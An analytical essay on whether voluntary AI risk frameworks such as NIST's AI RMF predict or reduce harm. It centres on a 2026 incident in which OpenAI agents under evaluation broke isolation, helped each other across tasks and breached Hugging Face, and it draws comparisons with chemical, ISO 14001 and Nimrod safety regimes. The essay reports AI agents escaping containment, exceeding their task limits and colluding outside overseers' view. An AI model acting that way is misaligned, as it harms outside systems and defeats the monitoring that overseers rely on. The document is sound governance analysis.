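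OpenAI already had a tool, chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have caught the agents. It uses software to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI applied it to many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not to these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made it in retrospect and tuned the monitor during its investigation to recognise the types of behaviour that had occurred.

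OpenAI had also left out many of the protections that customers' versions of its models have, to measure what the models could do without them. That is a legitimate reason to lower safeguards inside a test, but it is also a reason to strengthen the safeguards around the test, and OpenAI had not strengthened those enough.

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so a mapper could not have criticised it for lacking one. Since July it has been working on clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The intrusion at Hugging Face developed over days, so a 30-minute limit would have been quick enough if someone had received the alert.

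Most of this account of the missed signals comes from OpenAI itself. Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with METR and took no payment from OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13. Its investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, or OpenAI's planned remedies. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company still had not disclosed some matters. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but it may have left some out.

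### The failings beside NIST's items

Many AI RMF subcategories are so broad that, with hindsight, anyone can find one that covers a given failure. A stricter test is whether fully satisfying the subcategory would have required the control that was missing or broken. By that test, NIST's framework covered about half of what went wrong.

| What went wrong at OpenAI | Nearest AI RMF item | Result |
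|---|---|---|
| Reports from late May did not reach the leaders handling the July 5 incident | Govern 2.1, on clear responsibilities and lines of communication; Manage 4.3, on following a process for incidents | An item existed and the control failed |
| The evaluation went on after the June alert | Manage 2.4, on stopping systems that depart from their intended use | An item existed and the control failed |
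| The isolation controls did not hold, although OpenAI had tested them | Measure 2.7, on security and resilience | An item existed, if "security" includes containment, and the control failed |
| Chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations | Measure 2.4, on monitoring systems in production; Manage 4.1, on monitoring after deployment | No specific item existed |
| Agents on separate tasks exchanged messages and help | None | No specific item existed |
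| Evaluations resumed before OpenAI understood the earlier events | Manage 2.3, on responding to a newly discovered risk | No specific item on restarting existed |

A mapper working from documents would probably have given OpenAI a match for each of the first three rows, because the company had an incident plan, people responsible for security, and tested isolation controls. It would still earn those matches today, so its score would be about the same as before the reforms, even though the rules on stopping a run have changed a great deal.

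A mapper who could see internal records and asked for proof that the controls operated might have done much better. The obvious request under Manage 2.4 is for a record of what happened the last time somebody found an agent acting outside its permitted task. From late May onward, an honest answer would have been that a team noticed the behavior and the runs continued.

The mapper would have had to ask at the right time, though. If a lab maps itself once a year on a random date, the chance that the date falls within those 46 days is about 13 per cent (46/365). If it maps itself every quarter, the chance is about 50 per cent. A longer-standing weakness, such as unclear authority to stop a run, would have been easier to find because a mapper could have asked about it on any date.

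Isolation is harder to classify because NIST's security item, Measure 2.7, mainly concerns protecting an AI system from attackers, whereas OpenAI needed to protect everyone else from the system. A lab could thoroughly evaluate its defences against hackers, document the results and satisfy the item without checking whether its agents could escape their isolated environment.

The monitoring gap is more clearly a gap in the framework. NIST's two closest items apply to systems in production or already deployed. These agents were neither, so a lab could fully satisfy both items without monitoring any of its internal tests.

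Even a mapper who extended those items to internal tests might have missed the problem by looking at overall coverage. Suppose OpenAI had monitored a hypothetical 95 per cent of its agent runs, and the other 5 per cent were hacking tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in its customers' version could cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the evaluation behind the incident. If each unmonitored run was 100 times as dangerous as a monitored one, the unmonitored 5 per cent would account for 84 per cent of the risk (5/(5 + 0.95)). The mapper would have needed to ask which runs had no monitor and why.

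The design of the evaluation is another borderline case. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Measure 2.13 covers whether an organisation's tests and metrics are effective, and a diligent mapper could have used it to ask how many tasks had no known solution. But nothing in the measure identifies impossible tasks as a danger, so it would be unfair to say that NIST had called for this check.

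### Ten practices for agents under test

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for labs that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI. The practices supply much of what the table above shows is missing from the AI RMF.

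It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator set on the agents' task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed and do not consider it the main cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

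The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Until then, government guidance had concentrated on targets. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST presentation from May, described the agency's existing incident guide as being for cybersecurity incidents, and the roles for AI that fit its working definition were victim and target.

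| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Limit communication between agents; hold drills; score incidents by severity |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Securing the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning as well as network traffic; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep logs that agents cannot alter; stop affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
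| Recover | 7. Verified containment before a restart | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell companies whose systems the agents used, even if they were not the final target |

All three failings that lack a specific AI RMF item have one here. Labs should restrict agents to intended communication channels, monitor them during training and evaluation, and verify containment before letting them resume. Another practice, as the National Law Review summarises it, is to do a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to begin only when leaders are satisfied with the risk. If the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to do this before evaluations as well as before internal use, its advice would have been a clear hit.

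The definitions would also have changed how OpenAI handled the signs in May. Under them, an agent reaching the internet against its operator's restrictions is at least a near-miss and probably a control incident. A lab that scored severity and had to investigate similar agents would have found it harder to leave the matter with the team that noticed it.

This doesn't show that a mapping to the October practices would have predicted the July attack, because the agencies wrote the practices after it. Some of the need for them was apparent earlier, however. On May 14, twelve days before the first unintended internet access, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop found that ordinary monitoring might not capture unauthorised actions by agents, and that isolating one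 machine might not stop them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants also warned that agents' failures could outpace human responders.

So at least some specialists knew what the framework lacked before the incident, and an up-to-date list might have included it. But NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop report only in November, and the report may give more prominence to points that seemed important after the summer. NIST now plans to update its incident guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

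The practices also have gaps. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that they are written mainly for labs and offer little to the organisations that agents break into. He also points out that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in wider precautions, but his complaint about victims is a good one, because Hugging Face was not testing an agent in July and could not have carried out most of the ten practices.

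Some of the wording is also as vague as "regularly" in the AI RMF. For example, labs should use single-use infrastructure "where possible" and build mechanisms to stop agents "rapidly".

### Incidents at the other labs

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Anthropic mainly blamed its testing software and operational failures. According to the Mitiga executive in TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Govern 6.1, on risks from third parties, covers such arrangements, so the framework again had a relevant item, but the control failed.

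Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. If the May date is right, the breach happened before the Future of Life Institute's deadline, and the reviewers graded Google without knowing about it.

The same article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluations, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The executive's tally, which adds other documented cases, is over 80, so the total depends heavily on what one counts. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, several, or hundreds if each agent's part counts separately.

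These four companies also have the four highest overall grades in the July index. If incidents had nothing to do with grades, the chance that the four companies disclosing them would be exactly the top four out of nine is 1 in 126. A sceptic might conclude that a good grade is worthless, or even a bad sign. That doesn't follow, because the number of incidents a lab reports depends on three things:

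reported incidents = true rate × exposure × share detected and disclosed

The number of incidents reported for a lab depends on how often an agent run leads to an incident, how much the lab runs its agents in conditions where they could cause harm, and how often incidents are noticed and made public. A safer lab can easily report more incidents than a riskier one if it runs its agents more in those conditions, or if more of its incidents are noticed and made public.

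| | Safer lab | Riskier lab |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per agent run | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Exposure (agent runs) | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 12 |
| Share detected and disclosed | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Incidents reported | 16 | 3 |

The riskier lab's agents are three times as likely to cause an incident on each run, yet the safer lab reports more than five times as many incidents. Dividing reports by runs gives 0.0008 reported incidents per run for the safer lab and 0.00075 for the riskier one, which makes them look almost equally safe. The threefold difference appears only after adjusting for the incidents that nobody found or disclosed.

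The index makes the problem worse because ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one on reporting serious incidents. Openness therefore raises both a lab's grade and its number of reported incidents, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if the grades were unrelated to danger.

The safer lab in the example still had more incidents in total, 20 against 12. People whose systems the agents might attack have good reason to care about that total, whatever the rate per run. A lab that improves its practices while running ten times as many agents may become more dangerous to the outside world. Most scorecards would not show this because they cover a lab's practices but not how much it runs its models.

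The formula is also not a defence of the four labs, because anyone can excuse a long list of incidents by supposing that the company is unusually busy and honest. According to the TechRadar article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. These delays suggest that even the labs with the best grades are some way from detecting and disclosing 80 per cent of incidents promptly.

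Better data would help, though one year of it might not be enough. Suppose the two labs in the example published their exposure and everyone knew how many incidents each missed. If their true rates were equal, the smaller lab would still have three or more of the 19 reported incidents about one time in ten. Readers would need several years of reports, or many more runs, to be confident of a threefold difference.

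Labs that follow the October practices will already be testing their monitors by attacking them with planted misbehaviour. A lab could publish how often the monitors caught it and how many agent runs the lab had. Outsiders would then have rough figures for detection and exposure, and could start to tell a careful lab with many reports from a careless one with few.

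## Have voluntary standards reduced harm in other industries?

Outsiders can't yet compare incident rates at AI labs that follow a framework with those at labs that don't. Factories are easier to study because many American plants have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, and only some have adopted voluntary environmental standards. Researchers have used these records to test whether the standards reduce pollution, and the results vary by programme.

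Companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, and this self-selection makes it hard to judge the standard by comparing members with non-members. If mostly clean companies join, members will pollute less even if the standard changes nothing, while a useful standard may look worthless if mostly dirty companies join, perhaps to protect their reputations. Comparing changes in pollution instead of pollution levels solves only part of the problem, because a company that joins after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year anyway.

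### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

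The programme had much in common with the AI RMF. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but none set a limit on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. The programme required no outside check, and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

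King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members, and by 1996, 160 were. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants. To measure harm, King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its total was above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

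Dirtier companies were more likely to join, which is the opposite of the usual worry about voluntary programmes. King and Lenox suggest that these companies had the most to gain from the programme's technical advice and from the protection membership offered after an accident or in a lawsuit. Dirty companies tend to improve faster than clean ones, so the analysis had to account for how dirty each company was at the start.

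The table shows how much more a member improved each year than a non-member, on King and Lenox's scale, with standard errors in brackets. A negative figure means members improved more slowly.

| Comparison | Companies | Individual plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members with similar non-members | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.021 (0.008) |
| The same company or plant in and out of the programme | −0.070 (0.040) | −0.009 (0.021) |

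All four figures are negative. The difference of 0.045 is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The second row removes any lasting difference between companies, such as more careful reporting by members, but it depends entirely on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Neither of its figures is clearly different from zero. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed that improvement.

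The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 per cent over the period, but that total is poor evidence that the programme worked, because non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in improvement. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about 2. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

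Responsible Care could still have done some good that this comparison misses. King and Lenox suggest it may have turned the attention of campaigners and others towards non-members, who then reduced their pollution. If so, this benefit would not show up in the results, because the study compared members with those same non-members. Members may also have become better at preventing accidents or protecting workers, which the study did not measure.

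The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. So King and Lenox's result applies to the earlier version, in which companies assessed their own compliance. That version most closely resembles how a lab usually decides to call itself "aligned with" the AI RMF.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an environmental standard of the same kind as ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard described earlier. It requires a plant to review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but not to show that its pollution has fallen. A plant may itself declare that it conforms, though the International Organization for Standardization strongly encourages outside audits. Setting up the system and having it audited can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000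 per plant.

In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared more than 3,000 plants that American clean-air law classifies as major sources of pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after adjusting for each plant's past emissions and legal compliance, and for the possibility that plants already likely to improve had chosen to certify.

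The result depends heavily on how researchers make that last adjustment. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), a companion paper by the same two authors, covers 3,709 plants, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. It reports that regulators listed certified plants as breaking clean-air rules in 11.4 per cent of months in 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5 per cent for the others, a difference of about four days a year. (The paper's table gives 11.4 per cent as the average for all plants, so one of these figures is probably wrong.) After the adjustment, the estimated benefit of certification is about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

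Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each plant was to certify, given its size, inspections, emissions, past violations and surroundings. They then estimated the effect of certification on violations, correcting for unmeasured traits that might influence both. The correction suggested that plants with an unmeasured tendency to break the rules were more likely to certify, so simply comparing certified and uncertified plants would understate the benefit.

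If the model is right, the certified plants would, without certification, have spent about 19 per cent of their time breaking the rules, far more than the other plants did. That is possible, since frequently inspected plants were more likely to certify and plants with spotless records were among the least likely. But most of the estimated benefit comes from the model and does not appear in the raw averages. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent range of about 4 to 52 days a year.

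Fewer violations don't necessarily mean less pollution. Regulators listed a plant as out of compliance if it broke the procedural requirements of its permit, so a plant could improve its record partly by keeping better paperwork. The study of emissions is therefore more relevant to harm.

Other researchers have not found the same benefit. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance, including one by King, Lenox and a colleague. Nemati, Zheng and Hu add that heavily polluting plants may certify to relieve public pressure and avoid inspections. Among such plants, certification could have little effect or even be associated with higher pollution.

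Differences between countries may explain some of the disagreement. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's environmental rules are. In their earlier work on American plants, they did not claim that the standard would still work under weaker laws.

A certificate can also reduce harm at companies that don't have one. In Mexico's voluntary Clean Industry Program, the plants most likely to certify were those that could comply cheaply. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) found that the authorities seemed to use certification to decide where to send inspectors, which led to more and better-targeted inspections. Certification therefore gave regulators useful information, whether or not it changed the certified plants. A mapping of AI labs could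 be useful in the same way if a regulator had the power to inspect the labs with gaps.

### Real and symbolic adoption

These studies mostly treat all certified plants alike, although some plants put far more work into the standard than others. Aravind and Christmann (2011) separated them and found that plants that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than uncertified plants. Plants that had invested little time or money in maintaining their environmental systems did not differ significantly from uncertified plants, as Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports. When Aravind and Christmann compared all the certified plants with the uncertified ones, they also found no significant difference.

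This could explain why other studies disagree. Suppose certified plants that implement the standard properly emit 20 per cent less than similar uncertified plants, and the other certified plants emit the same as uncertified ones. If a quarter of certified plants implement it properly, the certified group emits 5 per cent less overall, which a study could easily miss. If three-quarters do, the group emits 15 per cent less. Two careful research teams could then reach opposite conclusions about the same standard because they sampled different plants.

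Aravind and Christmann's result does not prove that good implementation caused the better performance. A plant with capable managers will probably run its environmental system well, but it would probably also pollute less than other plants without one. Self-selection therefore also occurs after adoption, when companies decide how seriously to take the standard. Still, an outsider who wants to predict a plant's pollution would need to know how staff use the system, because the certificate alone predicted very little.

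Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified companies in China and found that they chose their level of compliance strategically, based on customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. All these companies had passed an audit, so passing did not ensure the same level of compliance.

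Whether companies keep voluntary commitments also depends on regulators. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study when industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if they were under heavy surveillance by regulators, and significantly less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law. They concluded that self-regulation can usefully supplement enforcement but cannot replace it.

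The finding about poor records fits Responsible Care, which attracted a disproportionate number of dirty companies and then relied on them to act without an outside check. A voluntary programme of this kind works worst for the companies the public most wants to change. Potoski and Prakash provide a little evidence against this. When they looked only at plants with perfect compliance records, the estimated benefit of ISO 14001 fell from 7.7 percentage points to 6.5, which suggests that plants with past violations gained slightly more. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

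According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has concluded from this research that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation. The more successful programmes often use third parties to check on members. Responsible Care had none of these checks built in during the period he studied, though campaigners and the government could still put pressure on its members.

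### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British military aircraft shows how a safety review can fail even when an independent adviser takes part. On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on part of the pipework that carried very hot air through the aircraft.

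The Nimrod already had a safety case for flying. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn it up with a team at the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. After a long inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*. It was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

The danger from hot pipes near fuel was long-standing. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the accident depended on flaws that designers added in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and earlier incidents should have served as a warning. The people who wrote the safety case therefore had a chance to find the fault before the accident. Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to prevent the loss.

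They missed it largely because most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a matter of completing the paperwork. Staff who believe a system is safe before they examine it have little reason to pursue an awkward detail, and the finished document then seems to confirm their belief.

The Nimrod's record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire. That record shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such fires happen less often than about once every 100,000 hours (3/300,000). If engineers last changed the relevant part of the design 60,000 flying hours ago, the limit for the current design is only about one fire every 20,000 hours. Thirty years of flying would also provide little evidence about a hazard that arises mainly on a type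 of mission the aircraft rarely flew in the past.

In 2004 BAE Systems gave the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, a "misleading impression" of its assessment of the hot-air pipes, according to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. Haddon-Cave held BAE substantially responsible for the failure of the safety case and said it had rushed the work and cut corners. An independent adviser who depends on the company's account of its own analysis can easily sign off on a hazard that nobody has properly examined. To avoid this, QinetiQ would have had to check for itself how BAE had assessed the pipes, or inspect them.

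Writing the safety case was more demanding than mapping a lab to the AI RMF. It meant considering the hazards of a particular aircraft and arguing that it was safe, while mapping only requires finding a practice for each item on a general list. New regulations had also led to the safety case, so it was hardly voluntary. These advantages did not help once the people involved had decided that the aircraft was safe. AI labs that write safety cases for their models could make the same mistake, particularly if earlier models have caused no serious accidents.

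One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, because safety cases that prevent accidents don't lead to public inquiries. But the Nimrod was not the only system whose paperwork hid a serious danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, organisations in Japan's nuclear industry strategically overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures.

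### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the standard most similar to the AI RMF. It comes from the same agency, is voluntary for most organisations, and lists desired outcomes under a few broad functions. Evidence that its adopters later had fewer serious breaches would be more relevant to AI labs than any findings about chemical plants, but a simple comparison of breach rates would be weak evidence, whatever the result.

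Organisations that adopt a security framework already differ from those that don't. Some have large security budgets and would have few breaches without one. Others, such as banks, adopt a framework because criminals constantly attack them. Some adopt one after a bad breach, much as heavily polluting companies joined Responsible Care, and their next year will probably be better whatever they do.

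Breaches are also harder to count than emissions because the victim may never notice them. As with AI incidents, an organisation that gets better at detecting attacks may report more breaches even if it suffers fewer. Mandatory reporting laws do not help to count breaches that nobody has found.

"Adoption" can also mean very little. One company might use the framework to decide which security systems to buy, while another maps its existing policies to it in an afternoon, and both could say in a survey that they use it. Given what Aravind and Christmann found, a study that counts both as adopters could easily find no effect even if serious users benefit a great deal.

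A study would provide stronger evidence if it followed the same organisations before and after they adopted the framework, checked which controls they ran, and counted breaches that come to light even if the victim isn't monitoring for them, such as those revealed by ransom demands or stolen records offered for sale. If those breaches fell compared with similar organisations that had not adopted the framework, that would be a good reason to expect some benefit from the AI RMF too.

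### What carries over to AI labs

The AI RMF resembles the 1990s version of Responsible Care more than it does any other programme with outcome studies. Both describe good management without setting a limit on harm, and neither requires an outside check. Given this record, a lab's statement that it follows the AI RMF is little reason to expect fewer incidents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate deserves somewhat more weight, because it requires an audit and some studies of ISO 14001 found a benefit.

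That conclusion assumes that the audits made the difference, which nobody has established. Potoski and Prakash call this a conjecture, though the plant managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that outside audits discouraged shirking. Their studies also covered different industries and years from King and Lenox's. Some other difference between the two programmes could explain the results.

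Nuclear power is a more hopeful example. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents at American plants. Few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a plant that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

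Advanced AI also has only a few developers, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. But they compete fiercely, and Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause. American regulators can't close a lab the way the commission could close a reactor. The nuclear institute's success is therefore better evidence for voluntary standards backed by a strong regulator than for the arrangement AI labs have now.

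Researchers disagree about how far such comparisons should go. According to Kierans and colleagues, some would apply the controls of other dangerous industries to AI with only minor changes, while others would choose a different model for each kind of harm. Kierans and colleagues favour the second approach. They also cite Rismani and colleagues, who found that methods for finding hazards in aircraft and medical devices reveal problems in machine-learning systems, but need continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable.

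Kierans and colleagues want the next version of the AI RMF to require labs to document how they trade off risks and why, and to include guidance against strategic overlooking. They hope this would lead labs to engage seriously with safety problems. It might, and a written reason is easier to challenge than a bare statement that a process exists. But BAE Systems also had to document its reasoning, so someone with access and a motive would still need to check whether the reasons were true.

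The statistical methods in these studies would be very hard to apply to AI labs because there are so few labs. King and Lenox's figure of −0.045 for companies rests on 8,908 yearly observations and has a standard error of 0.014. Nine AI companies followed for six years would provide 54 observations. If everything else were the same, the standard error would rise to about 0.18 (0.014 × √(8,908/54)), four times the size of King and Lenox's figure. A framework could therefore have a large effect on AI labs that no such study could confirm.

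AI systems also change much faster than chemical plants. King and Lenox could often compare a plant in 1996 with the same plant in 1990, when it was making similar products. A lab that adopts a framework in January may be running far more capable agents by December. If the new capabilities would otherwise triple the number of incidents and the framework prevents a third of them, the lab would still have twice as many as before, and a critic could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the framework had failed. The opposite happened in the chemical industry, where falling emissions made Responsible Care look better than it was.

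The lack of an agreed measure of harm may be the hardest of these problems to get around. Chemical emissions were not simple to measure either, as the toxicity weights that King and Lenox used had a correlation of only 0.43 with another set that the US Environmental Protection Agency was developing. But the law required plants to report pounds of each listed chemical, so researchers could try different weights. King and Lenox tried a third set, from Purdue University, and their findings did not change. People still disagree about which AI incidents to count, as the totals of roughly 30 and more than 80 for similar events in 2026 showed, and changing the weights cannot correct for an incident that one lab reports and another leaves out.

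## Do legal rewards and penalties make a mapping more truthful?

Short and Toffel found that polluting plants kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely, so legal pressure might also make AI labs' safety documents more reliable. Texas and Colorado passed laws that rewarded companies for following a recognised framework, such as the AI RMF, by offering them a legal defence, so a good mapping could save a company from a penalty. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it.

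### Defences for companies that follow a framework

Texas's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the state's attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation, document the correction and revise its policies. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a correctable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one.

Law firms disagree about what the defence requires. On DLA Piper's (2025) reading, a company need only comply "substantially" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the company must also have discovered the violation itself, for example through user feedback, red-teaming or a risk review.

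The stricter reading seems to fit the wording better. In the passage that DLA Piper quotes, the clause on frameworks ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense only as a way of discovering a violation. Under that reading, a company relying on the clause would have to prove both that its own review found the problem and that it substantially complied with the framework. Under the looser reading, a well-prepared crosswalk could be most of the evidence.

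Either way, a court would have to decide what "substantially" means. The hypothetical lab with 60 clear matches out of 72 might qualify if the court counted matches, but fail if the court gave more weight to the lab having no way to shut a system down. The legal standard could also change without an amendment to the law, because a new edition of NIST's profile would automatically replace the old one.

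Colorado's 2024 law required more. It offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework, such as the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, and had also found and fixed violations through red-teaming, user feedback or internal review, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). A company can't meet the second condition with paperwork alone, although it can choose a minor violation to find and fix.

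Nobody ever used this defence because Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. A narrower law, SB 26-189, replaced it, and the governor signed it on May 14, 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) confirms that the new law drops the protection for companies that follow NIST's framework. The new law's main duties begin on January 1, 2027, though a federal court has barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use risk frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. If so, the AI RMF may keep some legal value in Colorado, but companies can no longer rely on it for protection.

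There is a good argument for rewarding companies that discover their own violations. A lab that expects its red-team report to be used against it as evidence has a reason not to commission one, or to keep the findings vague. Legal protection for problems that the lab finds and fixes reduces that fear, so the lab may record gaps more honestly in its internal mapping.

### Fines for breaking a published policy

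California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models in 2024 and then convened a working group to advise on a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He signed the result, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

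Developers must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must regularly send the emergency office their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The internal-use requirement addresses a risk that the AI RMF's monitoring items leave out. However, labs have to send these assessments only to officials, so an outside mapper may never see them.

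SB 53 leaves the content of the safety framework largely to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The developer may change the plan at any time, but may not violate it or lie about it. A lab can therefore comply fully with a weak policy, or break the law by falling slightly short of a strict one.

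In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice must give their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. A lab can safely tell a regulator more about its defences against theft than it can publish, so it has less reason to be vague. An outsider who maps only the public version doesn't see the extra detail.

Writing a framework has also become easier. METR (2025) offers a sample framework, drawn mainly from the code's chapter on safety and security, with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in. A small developer could use it to find what it has overlooked, but a developer could also fill in the blanks in an afternoon without changing its safety practices.

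### What the incentives would do to matches and gaps

A legal defence based on documents gives companies a reason to describe every control, including those that don't work. A fine for untrue statements gives them a reason to delete descriptions of controls that don't work, but also to withdraw true promises that they might later break. The table uses Bayes' rule, with entirely invented figures, to show how much these responses could matter. It assumes that half of a lab's controls work and that the mapper counts any written description as a match.

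| Legal consequence and the lab's response | Working controls with a match | Failing controls with a match | Control works, given a match | Control fails, given a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 67% | 64% |
| Defence: the lab describes nearly everything | 90% | 70% | 56% | 75% |
| Fine: the lab deletes most false claims | 60% | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| Fine: the lab also withdraws half of its remaining claims | 30% | 5% | 86% | 58% |

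When following the framework gives a lab a legal defence, matches in the mapping become much less reliable. Gaps become more worrying, because a lab that can't produce a document even to escape a penalty probably has no control to describe.

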